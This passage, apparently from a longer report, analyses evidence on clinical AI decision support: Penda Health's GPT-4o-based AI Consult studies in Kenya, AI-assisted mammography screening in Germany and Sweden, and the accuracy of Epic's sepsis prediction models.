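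The developers also had to decide which problems should trigger a pop-up. Missing vital signs stayed red because officers need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Missing details of the patient's history produced so many red alerts that the developers relaxed the threshold, even though the requests for those details were often reasonable. They made these changes mainly by rewriting the instructions and examples sent to GPT-4o. An early design had only red alerts, so the developers added yellow for less serious problems. They added the green tick because officers kept waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

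Penda chose GPT-4o partly because models that reason at length would often have answered too late. When the tool went live, many simultaneous requests slowed it down, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

Even then, officers left many red alerts unresolved. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any category was red. The software also checked the records of officers without the tool, without showing them alerts, so Penda could calculate their rate too. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda then arranged for respected colleagues to coach the officers, and sent each officer their own rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

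Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also made the tool faster and its alerts more reliably visible. Ranking officers this way is risky, because an officer can improve the rate by following a wrong alert or by rewording the note until the colour changes.

### The study by Penda and OpenAI

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared visits to officers who had it with visits to officers who didn't, 39,849 visits in all. To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used the AI.

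The main comparison starts on 1 March, after the first month of adjustments. The error rates in this table are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

Half of the visits with AI still contained a treatment error by the physicians' standard. In the first month, before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and could have been due to chance.

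Almost all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the records. Those physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error (agreement beyond chance was 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect). But random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

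A more serious problem is that the physicians rated records and never saw the patients. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for officers without it. An officer who had always asked about allergies but only now began recording the answers would appear to make fewer errors. Fuller notes may therefore explain part of the large improvement in history-taking. They are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions, which the physicians also found.

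The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 rated the records and 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have learned to write notes that an LLM rates highly. The same doubt applies to their evidence that officers learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check of any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at 45% to 50% among officers without it. Officers with the tool may have been making fewer mistakes before any alert appeared, or they may have learned what to write in a note to avoid a red result. Sending actors with rehearsed symptoms to both groups would help separate these explanations, because the researchers would know what each officer had asked and done.

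The extra checking made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, a difference that would add more than an hour over 20 patients.

### How much a green tick is worth

An officer who sees a green tick may reasonably take it as approval. Korom and colleagues compared the colour of the last check with the physicians' ratings. They included the silent checks on officers without the tool. The table shows how often the physicians found an error.

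| Type of error | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Physicians found treatment errors twice as often in red visits as in green ones. But they still found a treatment error in a third of the green visits, and the colour gave almost no indication of whether the officer had chosen the right tests. The physicians' disagreements make these figures imprecise, but officers clearly should keep checking their own work after a green tick. Nobody has tested whether a green tick leads them to stop.

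The 12 patient safety reports that Penda's staff filed during the study show the same limits. Seven were about patients whose officers had AI Consult. In three of these, the tool had missed the problem, in one case a medicine that was unsafe in early pregnancy. In three others, it had given a warning that might have prevented or reduced harm if the officer had seen and followed it. One of these three patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, died. The tool had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing, but early in the rollout, red alerts did not always appear on the screen. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after silent checks had produced several red alerts. No report described harm caused by AI Consult's advice, although staff would be less likely to notice and report such harm if the advice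 had seemed reasonable.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. The trial was more independent than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation funded it, the global health nonprofit PATH sponsored it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

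The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Treatment was considered to have failed if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or other higher-level service, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a delayed referral or death. Family physicians decided which events counted as failures without knowing which group the patient was in.

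Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is therefore that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the data are consistent with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Michigan Public reports the adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

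### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The mix of clinics differed between the two groups. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, had 1,088 trial patients in the AI group and 401 in the non-AI group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as sicker patients, the AI group could have a higher overall failure rate even if the tool helps at both clinics.

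| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 400 (6%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 600 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 51 of 1,100 (4.6%) |

The failure rate is one percentage point lower with AI at each clinic but one point higher overall, because most of the patients with AI attended the clinic where failures are common. This is Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjustment largely compares patients within the same clinic, which avoids the problem. It also allows for differences between officers, so one officer with many patients and many failures influences the result less.

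The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to the tool's effect, but it depends on a statistical model and on only 196 failures. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

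Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as somewhat or fully unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

| Rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
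| Safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Officers fully followed about a fifth of the alerts, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice (40% versus 22%), so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But unsafe advice still influenced them in 25 of 42 cases (60%), almost the same as the 58% of harmful answers that officers fully or partly adopted with the first version. An officer who partly followed unsafe advice may have left out the dangerous part, so between 9 and 25 patients were exposed to it.

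A wrong alert in a Kenyan clinic could be hard to recognise, unlike the extreme doses that the intensive care doctors in London mostly stopped. The alert also appears as a correction, and the officer who sees it knows that most red alerts are right.

At the end of the earlier study, red alerts appeared in 35% of visits. At that rate, if each of those visits has one red alert, officers would act at least partly on safe advice in about 250 of every 1,000 visits and on unsafe advice in about 9. That seems like a good tradeoff unless the unsafe advice is far more dangerous than the mistakes the safe advice corrects. The trial did not compare those dangers. The review also covered only red alerts, so it can't show how many serious mistakes received a yellow bell or a green tick.

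### Were the officers wrong to ignore the alerts?

The same physicians judged 71.6% of the officers' responses to be unjustified. Officers had fully followed the advice in only 15 of these 716 responses. They had followed it partly in 487 and not at all in 214.

The physicians seem to have expected officers to follow safe advice completely. They approved of full compliance in 180 cases, the same as the number of safe alerts that officers fully followed, but approved of partial compliance in only 86 of 573. An officer may have had a good reason to do less than the alert suggested, such as the clinic running out of the medicine or the patient being unable to pay for a test. If the officer did not write the reason down, a physician who saw only the record would probably have called the response unjustified.

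Some officers also thought particular alerts were mistaken. One told Korom and colleagues that the tool showed red for injected medicines even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found about half of the recommendations helpful, and that the rest were seldom wrong. Safe and appropriate alerts can still be of no use to an experienced officer, and enough of them can cause alert fatigue.

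For these reasons, 71.6% probably overstates how often officers made a mistake. But requiring officers to acknowledge a pop-up does not ensure that they act on it. They did not act at all on 206 safe red alerts, and Penda's managers had already found that officers often ignored good ones.

### Why better records did not lead to measurably better outcomes

The six physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits in the trial. Officers with AI Consult had 74% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 71% higher odds for their treatment plan. The patients' results may not have reflected this because most mistakes do not cause treatment to fail within two weeks. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while treatment failed in only about 2% of the trial's patients. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the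 University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions in primary care get better on their own. For example, a patient given an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold usually recovers anyway.

Other benefits appear too late to be seen within 14 days. Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, and finding a baby's heart defect may make no difference that soon.

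Patients who were treated appropriately can even be more likely to seek further care than those who were not. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. If AI Consult persuades an officer not to prescribe an antibiotic, a disappointed patient may be more likely to return, and the trial counted a return visit with unresolved symptoms as a treatment failure.

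The records may also have improved more than the care did, since officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes without treating the patient any better. Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the specific decisions they examined. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without it. Officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose new cases of high blood pressure or to start treating it. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a useful improvement. Spending on antibiotics did fall, by about 15 US cents per patient. The LLM cost 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the tool. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the trial did not find the large increase in time seen in the earlier study.

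The officers without AI may also have learned from the tool. They worked in the same clinics as colleagues who used it, and a configuration error briefly gave some of them access. Some had probably also used AI Consult during the earlier rollout, which ended four days before the trial began. Any habits they picked up would have made the two groups more alike.

Finally, the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for a tool that officers could ignore. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial with the same assumptions about differences between officers would need about 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For rarer events such as hospital admission and death, the researchers estimated that it would need more than 100,000. The trial recorded 14 patients with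 such events in the AI group and 17 in the other group, and reviewers attributed none of the events to the tool. With so few events, the trial could not have detected a small increase or decrease in serious harm.

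## Breast cancer screening: wrong suggestions and double reading

Breast cancer screening programmes can test AI on far more people than the Kenyan trial could, because they examine large numbers of mostly healthy women in a standard way. They also had several layers of human review long before AI, so they show what happens when software adds to existing safeguards or replaces some of them.

### Two readers and a meeting

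A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for one every 18 to 24 months, and Germany's programme covers women aged 50 to 69. If radiologists see something suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In Germany they work independently, and if either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. The second reader can catch a cancer that the first overlooked, and the conference removes many of the readers' false alarms. However, a cancer does not reach the conference if both readers judge the mammogram normal.

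The second reader finds fairly few extra cancers for the work involved. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

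The second reading is not always independent. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist sees the first one's decision. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. A second reader may therefore defer to a colleague much as a clinician defers to software.

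Even two readers miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures showing that screening detected only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled round, tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* attributes missed cancers to dense breast tissue, tumours that develop with only minor signs, and readers' mistakes. According to Lång and colleagues, 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, so better reading could catch some interval cancers but probably not most.

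### Twelve wrong suggestions

Radiologists have used software to help read mammograms for decades, with mixed results. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of older detection software. The software raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers found, by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from normal tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best.

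In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions that seem to come from modern AI. Their 27 participants read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested category for each one, which the researchers had written but presented as the output of a newly developed AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

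| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, a very experienced radiologist rated five or six of the 12 mammograms correctly, while an inexperienced one got only two or three right. Like the first Pakistani trial, this study compared good advice with bad advice.

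The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Category 0 means the woman needs more imaging. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening* treats categories 1 to 3 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant. If a radiologist followed a wrong suggestion and changed a 4 to a 5, the rating would count as incorrect, but the woman would still have further tests. Changing a 4 to a 2 could leave a cancer undiagnosed. The fall in correct ratings therefore overstates the number of women who would have received the wrong care.

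The experiment differs from routine screening in other ways. Its suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 later cases, right after 10 correct ones. Each radiologist also decided alone, with no second reader or consensus meeting to correct the result. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong category can sway even experts, but it can't be used to estimate how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

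### Germany's safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study used software from the Berlin company Vara, and some Vara staff took part in the research. The software scored every examination and helped radiologists in two ways.

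The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, 57% of the total, as normal. Radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before opening the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software at first showed nothing. If a radiologist then judged the examination unsuspicious, an alert marked the area of concern and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Vara calls this the safety net. The software gave no label to the remaining examinations, which is a form of the abstention described earlier.

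These are the safety net's results for the 260,739 women in the AI group.

| Step | Number of examinations |
|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown because the radiologist had passed the examination | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts. This claim is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and may have flagged some of these cancers anyway.

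The radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not simply deferring to them. It is still unknown whether those rejections were correct. Any cancers missed in those 1,156 women may have appeared later as interval cancers, which the researchers planned to check for after two to three years.

The normal tag poses the opposite risk, that a radiologist will look less carefully at an image the AI has cleared. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the tag. In the control group, where radiologists could not see the tag while reading, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36, so the tag may have led them to miss about 16 cancers. But the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference. The AI group's radiologists also recalled slightly more of the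 women with a normal tag (1.2% versus 1.1%), which does not suggest that they looked less carefully.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

The two groups are hard to compare because the radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read all the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program.

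As a result, 59% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53% in the control group. The AI group therefore contained fewer suspicious examinations, which made the AI look less useful than it was. Radiologists who often used the AI may also have differed from those who rarely did. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for both the tag and the pair of readers, giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

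| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls were 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Before adjustment, the increase in detection was smaller and recalls were higher with AI, so the conclusion about recalls depends entirely on the statistical model. The researchers tested this model with a placebo in place of the AI and found an apparent effect of 0.8%. But the uncertainty was about 11 percentage points either way, so the test does not rule out a bias large enough to account for much of the 17.6%.

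The benefit of finding the extra cancers is also uncertain. More than half of the increase, 0.6 of 1.0 per 1,000 women, was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Without treatment, some cases would become invasive, but others would never cause harm, so some women would be treated unnecessarily. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

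PRAIM kept both human readers, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with no label. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, that policy would have spared 1,885 women without cancer a recall but missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag.

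### Sweden's risk scores

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) removed a human reader from most examinations. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Random assignment avoids the selection problem in PRAIM, but 16 mostly experienced radiologists did all the readings at one centre.

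In the AI group, the software Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Two radiologists also read any examination the software failed to score, so a software failure did not remove a layer of protection. Radiologists could refer difficult cases from either group to a consensus meeting.

The radiologists saw the score before they read the images. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The score was meant to influence the radiologists. Lång and colleagues expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman and a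 high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer.

The table shows how strongly the scores separated the first 39,996 women in the AI group by risk. It leaves out 306 women without a score, none of whom had a cancer found at screening.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 72 |
| 8 to 9 (one reader) | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
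| 1 to 7 (one reader) | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |

A radiologist had to read about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 to find one cancer. A second reading of those examinations would have taken a lot of time for very little benefit.

This method needs scores that mean the same thing in every clinic. The developers had calibrated Transpara to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but in these Swedish women 21% received a 1 and only 7% received a 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a related problem in a trial of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service, where the AI's results shifted when it began running on live cases and its thresholds needed recalibration. If scores at a clinic drift downwards, more women with cancer will lose their second reader without anyone deciding that they should.

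### The final results from Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines these results with the earlier counts of recalls and readings.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
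| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, which would put the saving at about 970 hours. The real saving may be smaller, because the remaining readings include all the high-risk examinations, which may take longer to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations in the safety-net range.

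The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening increased the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit set in advance. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its safety target and did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38, versus 48 without AI) and fewer of more aggressive types (43 versus 59), though these comparisons were only descriptive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates the certainty of the 12% reduction with a headline about fewer missed cancers. It also reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening.

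The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be chance, but its value to the women is harder to judge. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. With AI, that is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer appear later.

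AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the other 65 would presumably have shown up at the next screening round or later, or never have caused trouble. Finding a cancer one round earlier can be a benefit, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and most of the increase was in tumours no larger than 20 millimetres. DCIS cases also increased, but not low-grade ones, which are the least likely to become dangerous. The next screening round should show whether the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, in which case the AI group would then have fewer cancers.

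### Why strong bias can leave good results

Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions misled even experts, while both screening programmes found more cancers with AI. One explanation is that the AI in the screening programmes was wrong less often. In the experiment, very experienced radiologists were right in 82.3% of cases with a correct suggestion and 45.5% with a wrong one. At those rates, their average accuracy would be 71% if 30% of suggestions were wrong and 80% if only 5% were.

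This explanation is less convincing for the women who have cancer. Among the first women in MASAI's AI group, 15% of the cancers found at screening had scores below 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that the same version of Transpara gave 55% of interval cancers a score below 10. If these shares held for all of MASAI's 338 screen-detected and 82 interval cancers, about 95 of the 420, or 23%, would have scored below 10. That is not far from the 30% in the experiment. However, many of the interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, and a score of 9 is still some warning.

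The form of the advice probably matters too. Dratsch's participants saw a specific category that they could adopt, whereas a risk score only places a woman in a group, and the radiologist still has to find the cancer. MASAI's radiologists were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, yet they recalled only 39% of these women. PRAIM's radiologists also rejected most alerts. Radiologists in both programmes evidently kept making their own decisions when the AI raised an alarm.

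Consensus conferences also protect against false alarms. In PRAIM's AI group, 32,341 examinations went to a conference and 11,603 led to a recall, so the conferences cleared nearly two thirds of the women they discussed. This helps explain how an AI can flag many healthy women without causing many unnecessary recalls. The conferences do not help women whose cancer nobody has flagged.

The good results may also depend on how much radiologists trust the AI. In MASAI, the gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because the radiologists learned to use the AI and perhaps came to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much in later years. Neither programme lasted long enough to show whether radiologists would lose skill.

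A programme can reduce this risk by hiding the AI's opinion until the radiologists have finished. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as an independent third reader whose results the radiologists could not see. If its score passed a set threshold, the examination went to the consensus conference even when both radiologists had cleared it. This lets the conference consider a cancer that both radiologists missed, but it does not reduce the number of readings.

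### Cancers with one reader

MASAI's system gives the least protection to cancers in examinations scored 1 to 7. The software does not mark them, and only one radiologist examines the images, having seen the low score and knowing that cancer is extremely rare at that score. If that radiologist clears the examination, it does not go to a consensus meeting. The next chance to catch the cancer is when the woman notices a symptom or returns for her next screening, up to two years later.

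A woman's own observations can help even at the first screening. The Swedish programme also recalls women who report a lump or another symptom when the mammogram cannot rule out cancer. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls were for this reason. This layer depends on neither the AI nor the radiologist's reading of the image, but it works only once the woman can feel or see the cancer.

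Removing the second reader probably caused few cancers to be missed overall. At 0.44 per 1,000 women, second readers would be expected to add about 23 cancers in a group the size of MASAI's. If 15% of these scored below 10, the same share as among cancers found in the trial, single reading would have missed about three. Cancers that only a second reader notices are likely to be subtler, so the share scoring below 10 may be higher, but even at 50%, single reading would have missed about 12. Both figures are well below the 76 additional cancers found in the AI group. However, these estimates are for the whole group, and the women whose cancers are missed are not the same women who gain a diagnosis.

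Invasive lobular cancer may be at particular risk because it often looks subtle on a mammogram. It was the only major type found less often with AI than without it in MASAI (31 cases compared with 40). The difference could be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues cite one study that does not support the idea that AI gives these cancers low scores, but they also cite a Spanish study in which AI-supported reading found relatively fewer of them. Counting MASAI's interval cancers by type and AI score would help settle the question.

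A better AI will not necessarily protect these women. In the Norwegian study, an older version of Transpara gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

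## The Epic sepsis model and hospital monitoring

A hospital can find out how many cases a sepsis warning tool misses by comparing its alerts with the records of every patient who developed sepsis. Similarly, breast screening programmes learn how many cancers they miss by counting those that appear between rounds.

Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and it issues an alert if the score is above a threshold the hospital sets. Unlike the AI Clinician in the London simulation, the model does not suggest doses.

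### Two thirds of cases missed

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The table is based on the paper's counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
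| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the rest even though it flagged 18% of all stays. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 developed sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Michigan's result was 0.63, while Epic's own fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

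Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which don't precisely show whether or when a patient had sepsis. Timing matters because the first version of the model also used antibiotic orders to calculate its score. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help much.

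An individual doctor would have had trouble noticing the sepsis cases the model missed. At Michigan's rates, a doctor who cared for 200 patients would see about 32 false alarms, four correct alerts and nine cases of sepsis with no alert. The false alarms interrupt the doctor's work, but the missed cases look like ordinary late diagnoses. To count them, someone has to list all the sepsis cases and check which ones had an alert.

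### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems that had all adjusted it. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

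| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%.

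The differences between sites strongly support local testing. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth and so a larger share of its patients could trigger false alarms.

The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, since Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model flagged about 42% of all cases. An early warning might have done little for people who were already so ill, but a hospital that applied the 60% to all its sepsis patients would overestimate how well the model protects them.

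Correct alerts usually came early enough to be useful. Their median lead time before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis) ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. The study did not measure whether the alerts improved patient outcomes.

Epic told the researchers that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Vaidya reports for TechTarget that Epic responded to an analysis of earlier studies of its tools by pointing out that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the current product, but it does not apply to patients at hospitals that still use the original.

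### Counting patients or counting alerts

The same sepsis model can look good or poor depending on whether the hospital evaluates it by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic model, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

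The researchers first counted each hospital stay once, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. When they instead assessed the scores every hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

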